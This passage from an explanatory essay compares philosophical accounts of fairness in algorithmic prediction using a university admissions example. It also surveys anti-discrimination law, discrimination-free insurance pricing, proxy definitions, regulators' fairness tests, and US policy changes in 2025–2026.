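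Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers another explanation in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* He thinks the real duty is to avoid causing additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off, perhaps together with a duty not to become implicated in injustice. Suppose two applicants have suffered equally serious injustices, but only one of them got a lower exam mark as a result. Hellman's principle gives the university a reason to discount that mark, whereas the duty to avoid additional harm applies to both applicants.

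Eidelson himself objects to many accurate predictions because they preserve patterned inequality, in which advantages and disadvantages follow race, sex or another socially important trait. When race correlates with skills, employers use it to judge people. Members of the disadvantaged group then have less reason to acquire skills, which seems to confirm the employers' view. Segregation and stigma make this worse. Eidelson's objection does not depend on the pattern's history, because these harms would be just as serious if it had arisen innocently.

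Perfect prediction would not solve this problem, because an employer who knew how well each applicant would perform would still hire few people from a group with worse schools. Real predictions make it worse, because even members of that group who would do very well tend to look less promising on paper. But Eidelson would not relax a lender's criteria if so many new borrowers lost their homes that the pattern got worse.

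This explains why an institution should care about group differences even when nobody can trace their causes. But it gives Aliyah a weaker complaint of her own, because she benefits on the grounds that helping her improves the pattern, and an equally disadvantaged person from another group might get nothing.

### Predictive justice

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a prediction can be unjust before anyone uses it. On their view, a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. This permits some differences in accuracy, but not those the developers could reduce without such a disproportionate loss.

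It also matters why a model works less well for one group than another. Some software that watches for exam cheating works less well for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Lazar and Stone consider this worse than an equally large difference that arises by statistical accident. They think the difference in Hedden's coin example is only such an accident, since nobody in either room is oppressed and nothing depends on the predictions. An unjust model is also worse if a government or a large company endorses it, because powerful institutions do more to sustain the injustice.

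Lazar and Stone want to keep these judgements separate from judgements about decisions. If developers alter a prediction to get the decisions they want, nobody can justify those decisions by pointing to the prediction. Developers may also impose their own view of a just society without democratic approval. Lazar and Stone therefore recommend testing a model at a range of reasonable cut-offs and leaving the choice of cut-off to whoever has authority over the decision.

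### Would the evidence still work in a just world?

Loi and colleagues compare two ways of deciding where to send police patrols. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to locate violent crimes that people have just reported. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents face more searches, arrests and shootings as a result. Many people will still find the forecasts less fair than the cameras, even if the crime records are accurate.

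The researchers argue that counterfactual fairness cannot explain why the forecasts seem less fair than the cameras. If a neighbourhood's racial makeup had been different, banks and officials might have invested in it, and fewer crimes would happen there now. The cameras would then record fewer crimes, and the forecasts would be lower. Race therefore affects both systems' results through the same history. Both systems also seem to violate Hellman's principle, and both operate in the society whose injustice Lazar and Stone take into account. A difference in error rates doesn't explain the contrast either. Police could require stronger evidence before acting on the forecasts, so that both systems made equally many mistakes, and the forecasts would still seem less fair.

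Loi and colleagues propose the Counterfactual Independence Principle, which starts with a test of the evidence:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
4. The evidence passes if it would, and fails if it would not.

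Camera footage passes because a camera would record an attacker in a just society too. Crime records fail if segregation, poor schools and a lack of investment have caused some places to have more crime, since crime would be spread more evenly without them. But records of thefts at a busy station pass, because crowds attract pickpockets anywhere. Records of a series of recent burglaries on one street also pass.

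The researchers also apply the test to three reasons why a patient might benefit less from a scarce drug:

| Reason | Does the evidence pass? | Could practical support fix the problem now? |
|---|---|---|
| A genetic variant affects how the body processes the drug | Yes | No |
| Type 2 diabetes makes the drug less effective | Yes, even if injustice made diabetes more common | No |
| Low income or unstable housing makes it hard to attend appointments or store the drug | No, because with equal access it would not matter | Yes |

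Injustice may have contributed to both the diabetes and the unstable housing. The test distinguishes between them because the drug would work less well in someone with diabetes even in a just society.

Evidence that fails the test can still be useful. Loi and colleagues say that institutions should be more cautious about using such evidence to impose burdens, but have an additional reason to use it to help people. A hospital that learns poor patients miss appointments should offer them transport instead of refusing treatment. A city can use crime records to decide where to improve street lighting or pay for mediation between neighbours. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, had already argued that excluding inputs or equalising predictions by race was superficial at best, and that courts should respond to risk with support where they can.

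### How far the test can go

Loi and colleagues consider the objection that injustice has shaped so much of society that nobody can imagine removing it and leaving the rest alone. They reply that this goes too far, because the optics of a camera and the chemistry of a drug do not depend on segregation. The test also doesn't require imagining a person as another race, which some critics consider incoherent. It does require predictions about a society nobody has observed, but Loi and colleagues think reasonable confidence is enough. Eyewitnesses would almost certainly still be useful in a just society, while postcodes would probably be much less useful for predicting who repays loans.

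Other cases, such as criminal records, are less clear. Eidelson thinks these records would surely still predict reoffending if injustice had played no part in who got them. Loi and colleagues think the link could well disappear, because unjust conditions can keep pushing people towards crime and discriminatory policing affects who has a record. This is a disagreement about fact, and whether the test restricts most criminal risk scores or hardly any depends on who is right.

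Evidence may also depend on injustice only in part, and a pass-or-fail test would not show how much. Suppose one district has 30 robberies a month and another has 10, but in a just society they would have 15 and 10. The records would still show more robberies in the first district, but the difference would be 5 instead of 20.

The claim about counterfactual fairness is correct for the original definition, but path-specific fairness can distinguish the two policing systems. One could permit the effect of race through crimes that are happening now and forbid its other effects. The cameras would pass because they respond only to those crimes, while the forecasts would fail because past crimes affect them whether or not anything is happening now. But this kind of rule doesn't help in the medical cases. Diabetes and unstable housing both reduce the benefit a patient would actually get, so permitting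 effects through that benefit would permit both. The test gives a reason for treating one route as fair and the other as unfair.

The distinction between burdens and help is harder to apply. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that patrols could be supportive if officers behaved like helpful neighbours. Residents of a dangerous area may want more police and also fear being searched by them. A university with one place left helps one applicant by refusing another.

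### Measuring schools and neighbourhoods directly

The accounts so far mostly start with a disadvantaged person or group and look for the injustice behind the disadvantage. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure the social conditions directly. They define a social determinant as a variable that describes a place or institution instead of a person, and that varies largely because of social forces such as public spending. It can be an average over people only if the group's boundaries don't depend on what the average measures.

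School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies because a government can improve the schools there, but the postcode itself is only a label and does not qualify.

The researchers illustrate the danger of relying on group membership with a college that reserves places for an underrepresented minority. Applicants come from a rich region and a poor one, and more of the minority live in the poor one. Within each region, preparation does not depend on race. Let nₐ be the number of minority applicants, n_b the number of other applicants, and η the minority's share of places divided by its share of applicants. The minority's admission rate is then r times everyone else's, where

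r = η / (1 + (1 − η) × nₐ / n_b)

Tang and colleagues prove that the college can end up requiring a higher score from non-minority applicants from the poor region, who had worse schools, than from minority applicants from the rich region. This happens whenever, for every score, the share of people who achieve at least that score in the rich region is less than r times the share in the poor region.

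For example, suppose that 300 minority applicants and 700 others compete for 200 places, and the college reserves 90 for the minority. Then η is 1.5 and r is about 1.9. If the college fills each group's places from both regions in proportion to the number of applicants, it takes the top 30% of minority applicants from the rich region and the top 16% of other applicants from the poor region. Suppose also that scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each region. If the rich region's average is 10 marks higher, the other applicants from the poor region need about 5 fewer marks than the minority applicants from the rich region. If it is only 2 marks higher, they need about 3 more. The same quota is more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal.

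This paradox depends on how the college fills its places. The formula follows if the college takes each group's applicants from the regions in proportion, as in the example. If the college instead set a single cut-off for each racial group, any quota that raised the minority's share would give everyone else a higher cut-off, however unequal the regions were. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out racial discrimination within regions and schools.

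Conditions can also vary widely among people with the same sensitive attributes. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived areas. The areas did not necessarily cause these differences, since people with more money can choose where to live.

The researchers found a similar pattern in about 54,000 breast screening records from an American healthcare system. White women in poor areas had their first screening, on average, more than three years later than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poor area, giving women there the rich area's screening ages raised the number screened before or at the onset of cancer from 1,367 to 1,461. The researchers do not claim to have measured any real policy's effect.

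A developer could treat an area's deprivation as another sensitive attribute and require equal predictions for rich and poor areas. Tang and colleagues also propose comparing results between such areas, but they want to use the comparison to find conditions that need changing. A developer cannot do that by making a model ignore those conditions.

In the admissions example, measuring schools could change who benefits from an adjustment. Suppose that poor schools lower marks by 12.5 and that 90% of group 1 but only 10% of group 0 attend them. This produces exactly the 10-mark gap. The university can now compare applicants with the average for their type of school instead of the average for their group:

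| Applicant with 66 marks | Residualised by group | Residualised by school |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, poor school | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| Group 1, good school | 63.5 | 57.9 |
| Group 0, poor school | 58.5 | 64.1 |

With a cut-off of 62, the university would still admit equal shares of the two groups, because the difference in schools accounts for the whole gap between them. But it would now give credit to the people whose schools had held them back, including the applicant who had to appeal to the panel.

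### The 10 marks and the 4 points

Suppose that the underfunding of those schools was unjust. The further 4 points that group 1 loses after admission could come from prejudiced lecturers, or from paid work that students need because past discrimination made their families poor. The accounts then give the university different advice:

| Account | The 10-mark exam gap | The further 4 points |
|---|---|---|
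| Compounding injustice | A reason to discount it, which may be outweighed | The same if past injustice causes the loss |
| Patterned inequality | Offset it if this weakens the pattern | The same, whatever the cause |
| Predictive justice | Keep its effect in the prediction | Remove them only if grades understate what group 1 learns |
| Counterfactual independence | Low marks may count against an applicant | Be cautious about counting group membership against her, but use it to offer support |
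| Social determinants | Measure and improve the schools | Find out which conditions cause the loss |

On Hellman's view, P has a claim to some allowance for her school, but not necessarily the full 10 marks. The full prediction puts her 3 points below the cut-off and 6 points below Q, so the case for admitting her is stronger if there is room for both. The 4 points are more complicated if prejudiced lecturers cause them, because P has not met those lecturers yet. The university would be penalising her for a wrong that its own staff had not yet committed. That is surely objectionable, but it does not clearly compound a past injustice against her.

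Eidelson's argument supports residualising if admitting more of group 1 weakens the pattern. The university would have to check that the higher failure rate among those students didn't strengthen the stereotype instead.

Lazar and Stone's principle favours the full prediction if grades correctly measure what students learn, because switching to it would improve accuracy for both groups. The full prediction's typical error is 8 points in each group, compared with 8.2 for the averaged prediction and 9.2 for the residualised one. But if lecturers give group 1 grades that are 4 points too low, the full prediction understates what those students will learn. Removing the 4-point deduction would then make the prediction more accurate for group 1 without making it less accurate for group 0, and would raise P's score from 59 to 63.

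Loi and colleagues' test also leads to 63 if injustice causes the 4-point loss, whether through prejudice or poverty. Poor preparation resembles diabetes in their medical example, because someone who knows less mathematics would probably earn a lower grade in a just society too. Group membership would not predict a lower grade in a just society, so the university should be reluctant to refuse P because of it. The university could still use group membership to decide whom to offer a grant. The unaware prediction also partly fails the test. The extra 0.08 it gives each mark comes from using marks to guess group membership, and marks could not be used to guess it if the schools were equal.

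In Tang and colleagues' view, neither number is a fact about P that the university should simply correct. To explain the 4-point loss, the university could compare it across departments and across students with different amounts of financial support, to learn whether fairer marking or larger grants would reduce it.

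## What insurance, lending and employment rules require

Legislatures and courts have ruled out some of the adjustments the university is considering. Their rules show where people draw the line between protecting a variable and equalising results when they have to decide. The rules do not prove what is just, and they differ between countries and change with governments.

### Treatment and impact

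American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of a sensitive attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in a case against the Duke Power Company, which required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements hurt Black applicants, and neither had much to do with doing the job well.

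The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the rest of the government, describes how such an employment case now proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
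3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

European Union law has a similar pair of categories, direct and indirect discrimination.

| Category | What it covers | What can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US employment) | Treating people differently because of the attribute | A genuine requirement of the job, but never for race |
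| Disparate impact (US employment) | A neutral practice that falls harder on one group | Business necessity, unless an equally effective alternative has less impact |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | Treating someone less favourably because of the attribute | Very little, mainly genuine requirements of a job (the rules on age are looser) |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage | A legitimate aim, if the means are appropriate and necessary |

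Suppose an American employer hired people with the formulas from the admissions example. If it averaged out, it would hire 58% of group 0 and 21% of group 1, a ratio of 0.36. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of disparate impact, so the employer would have to show that its test was related to the job. If it residualised, the ratio would be 1 and it would have no gap to justify. But in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores, or using separate cut-offs, based on race or sex. The ban includes percentile scores within ethnic groups. The employer therefore may not remove the gap by adjusting people's scores.

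New Haven, Connecticut, faced both prohibitions when white firefighters did better than others on its fire department's promotion exam. The city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

### The discrimination-free price

The choice is especially clear in insurance because insurers charge people according to predicted risk. In 2011 the European Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The European Commission's guidelines still let insurers use factors that correlate with sex if they are risk factors in their own right. For example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men than women have one.

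Deleting sex from the pricing model does not guarantee that it stops affecting the price, because engine size may then act as a proxy for it. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) instead average out the sensitive attribute and call the result the discrimination-free price.

Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers. In group 0, 20% drive long distances, and in group 1, 80% do. A driver from group 0 costs the insurer 300 a year if she drives little and 500 if she drives a lot. A driver from group 1 costs 100 more in either case. Where the price depends on group, the table gives group 0 first:

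| Price | Low mileage | High mileage | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 300 / 400 | 500 / 600 | 340 | 560 |
| Unaware | 320 | 580 | 372 | 528 |
| Discrimination-free | 350 | 550 | 390 | 510 |
| Residualised | 410 / 290 | 610 / 490 | 450 | 450 |

Under the unaware price, high mileage adds 260 to the premium, although it adds only 200 to any driver's claims. The extra 60 arises because most high-mileage drivers belong to group 1. The discrimination-free price removes the 60, but members of group 1 still pay 120 more on average because more of them drive long distances.

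Residualising closes that gap by charging low-mileage drivers 410 if they are in group 0 and 290 if they are in group 1. If the groups were men and women, European law would forbid this. The insurer could equalise the two distributions of premiums without using group only by charging everybody 450, whatever their mileage.

Competitors can undercut an insurer that charges the discrimination-free price. Low-mileage drivers cost 320 on average, so a rival that simply deletes group can offer them 340 and still make money. The first insurer would be left with high-mileage drivers, who pay 550 and cost 580. An insurer can afford the discrimination-free price more easily if regulators require it of all insurers.

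The premiums may also fail to cover the claims. If high-mileage drivers from group 1 cost 700 instead of 600, equal weights give prices of 350 and 600, which average 475, while claims average 490. Lindholm and colleagues allow the insurer to choose other weights, and a weight of 60% on group 1 would raise the average price to 490.

An insurer needs data on group to average it out, and many customers would not want to disclose their ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that can learn from a portfolio in which only some customers have disclosed the attribute. On invented data, it was much more accurate than a model trained only on the customers who had disclosed it.

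### The actuaries' dispute

Some researchers also want insurers to meet group criteria such as statistical parity. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) reply with an example in which the price that seems obviously right fails such criteria. A customer has two permitted characteristics, X₁ and X₂, and a sensitive one, D. Her claims have a mean of X₁ and a variance of 1 + X₂². D adds no further information about her claims, so the natural price is X₁. But D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, so this price fails statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity.

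They object most strongly to parity. X₁ and D are correlated only because of who this insurer's customers happen to be. A competitor whose customers show no such correlation could go on using X₁, while this insurer would have to charge everyone the same. The competitor could then take the customers who are cheapest to insure.

At any given price, customers have the same average claims whatever their D. Predictive parity fails only because the spread of claims differs, since D carries information about X₂, which the price leaves out. The price would still satisfy a regulator who asks only whether it means the same expected cost in every group.

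Lindholm and colleagues present the result as a puzzle and ask for comments. Their example shows that a price can fail all three criteria without using D as an input or inferring it. The example doesn't show that the permitted characteristics are fair, because it takes the division between permitted and sensitive characteristics as given. If group 1 drives further because landlords near the city centre once refused to house its members, the average surcharge of 120 passes on the cost of that exclusion, and the discrimination-free price doesn't correct for it. An insurer that thinks this is unjust has to charge less for mileage or persuade someone else to pay.

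The insurer may also charge more than the predicted cost. Insurers often charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, and this can reintroduce a difference between groups.

### What counts as a proxy

Both sides in this dispute oppose discrimination by proxy. Michael Tschantz showed in *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) that people who condemn it disagree about what it is. Some definitions depend on statistical association, some on causes and some on intentions.

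Mileage is a proxy for group under a purely statistical definition, because 80% of high-mileage drivers belong to group 1. Removing proxies would then require the insurer to ignore mileage and charge everyone 450. Under a definition based on intention, mileage is a proxy only if the insurer chose it to charge group 1 more.

The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed in 2020 that a neutral input discriminates by proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its association with the forbidden trait. By this test, mileage is partly a proxy in the unaware price, to the extent of 60 out of 260. In the example with X₁ and X₂, X₂ is not a proxy, despite its correlation of 0.9 with D, because D itself has no predictive power. Their account also explains why deleting the most suspicious inputs rarely works. As long as the forbidden trait itself predicts the outcome, a flexible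 model will rely on another proxy when one is removed.

But the size of the proxy effect depends on what else the insurer has measured. Suppose members of group 1 cost 100 more only because they drive more at night. If the insurer installs a device that records night driving, group no longer adds anything to the prediction, so there is nothing to average out. Group 1 would pay 560 on average and group 0 would pay 340, the same as if the insurer had used group openly. Each premium would still be the best estimate, but the pricing would no longer count as discrimination by proxy.

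Hellman's lender replaced salary with other inputs that discrimination may also have affected. If those inputs predict repayment in their own right, they are not proxies under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, so removing proxies would leave them in place. Someone who objects to them needs an argument about injustice instead.

### What regulators ask insurers to test

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using external data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes tests that the state's insurance regulator drafted for life insurers in 2023. An insurer would estimate each customer's race from their name and address, then check whether race predicted approvals or premiums. It could first control for a few approved factors. The insurer would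 fail if a racial difference was statistically significant and exceeded 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% of the average premium. It would also fit its model with and without race, and look for non-traditional inputs whose weight changed.

The regulator has never adopted these tests. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing any such testing in their reports for 2024 and 2025. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a June 2026 version extends the waiver to car and health insurers and keeps it in place until the state adopts testing rules. Insurers must still comply with the rest of the regulation, which covers how they govern their models.

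New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance in July 2024 that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), requires insurers to carry out a three-step assessment. The insurer checks for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, looks for a legitimate explanation, and then searches for a less discriminatory alternative. These steps closely follow the American disparate-impact test. The department suggests several ways to measure disparities, such as the ratio of approval rates, but according to Huang and Hooker it doesn't settle whether insurers should compare whole groups or only people with similar risks.

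Huang and Hooker compare two kinds of test. Conditional parity requires people with the same approved risk factors to pay the same on average, whatever their group:

E(premium | risk factors, A = 0) = E(premium | risk factors, A = 1)

The proxy test fits two regressions of premiums, one without group membership and one with it, and measures how much the coefficient on a suspected proxy changes.

Neither test detects the problem with the unaware price in the example above. The price satisfies conditional parity because drivers with the same mileage pay the same. It also passes the proxy test, because the premium is exactly 320 plus 260 for high mileage, so adding group to the regression changes nothing. To find the proxy effect, an auditor has to use claims instead of premiums as the outcome in the regression. Adding group then lowers the weight on mileage from 260 to 200. America's Federal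 Trade Commission used claims this way when it investigated credit scores in car insurance in 2007.

Both tests can detect premiums that depend on something outside the list of approved factors. Huang and Hooker tried them on quotes that ProPublica collected from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. The quotes were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record. After controlling for average claims in each area and whether it was in Chicago, they found that every insurer charged more in mostly non-white areas, by between $34 and $158 a year.

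All 34 insurers failed conditional parity. Huang and Hooker reversed the usual burden of proof, so an insurer passed only if the data showed that its gap was small enough. They required the gap to be within 5% of the average premium, as in Colorado's draft, and the ratio of prices to be between 0.8 and 1.25. If they had used only the ratio, 17 would have passed.

The proxy test at first flagged no insurers because the usual formula overstated the uncertainty about twelvefold. That formula treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same premiums. With the correct formula, the weight on area claims shifted significantly for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it shifted by more than the researchers' chosen threshold of 10%.

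The two results are more closely related than they look. By the standard formula for a variable left out of a regression,

shift in weight = remaining price gap × overlap

where the overlap measures how strongly area claims predict whether an area is mostly non-white, given the Chicago variable. The overlap is about 0.09 for every insurer, because they all quoted for the same zip codes. The proxy test therefore adds little about whether minority areas pay more. It differs mainly because it divides the shift by the weight that each insurer gives to area claims:

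| Insurer | Extra premium in minority areas | Shift in weight | Flagged by proxy test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 9.3% | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |
| Garrison | $34 | 7.8% | No |

USAA Casualty is flagged for a $35 gap because its prices depend little on area claims, while Metropolitan Group is not flagged even though its gap is more than three times as large. A regulator who cares about what people pay should look at the size of the gap.

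The figures do not show that any of these insurers discriminated. Huang and Hooker used neighbourhood averages instead of data on individual customers, their claims data were some years older than the quotes, and they controlled for only two variables. Legitimate factors missing from the data may explain the differences, and the industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis on similar grounds.

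### Federal and state changes since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. The order's objection, as quoted by the Justice Department, was to a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

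For employment, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way of exposing probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks meet this standard. On this reading, the employer who hired 58% of one group and 21% of the other would face little legal risk.

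The opinion guides federal officials but does not change the statute. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain possible. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statute, has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines.

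In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule on lending, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, which took effect on July 21. The bureau will no longer use disparate impact to enforce the act. The rule also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account by consumer lawyers, argues that it practically eliminates those run for profit. Lenders thus face less federal pressure to narrow gaps between groups and have less freedom to consider race when doing so.

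On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second lawsuit to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

Colorado has retreated too. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a replacement signed in May 2026 drops this duty. The new law takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, by contrast, an employment law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected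 groups. Whether the zip code ban covers an employer who uses them to predict commuting time depends on which definition of a proxy the legislators meant.

### Adjusting for race after the 2023 ruling

In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. If the groups in the admissions example are races, residualising gives P 10 marks for belonging to group 1, which is very hard to reconcile with that ruling. The 9-point bonus has the same legal problem, although stating it openly makes it easier to debate.

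Averaging out is harder to classify, because the university uses race to estimate the weights but not to distinguish between applicants. A court might see this as a way of keeping race out of the decision, or it might object that race influenced the formula.

Adjusting by school looks safer, because the university would give the same allowance to anyone from a poor school, but its reasons for doing so could still matter. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites, among other things, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy. A lower court had upheld that policy, so the office's view is not settled law. Still, a university that wants to make allowances for applicants from poor schools would be wise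 to collect evidence that those schools lower applicants' marks.

The 2023 ruling also lets universities consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, as long as they judge her as an individual. P could describe what her school lacked and what she did about it, and the university could give her credit for that, but it could not assume her story was worth 10 marks because that was the average for her group.
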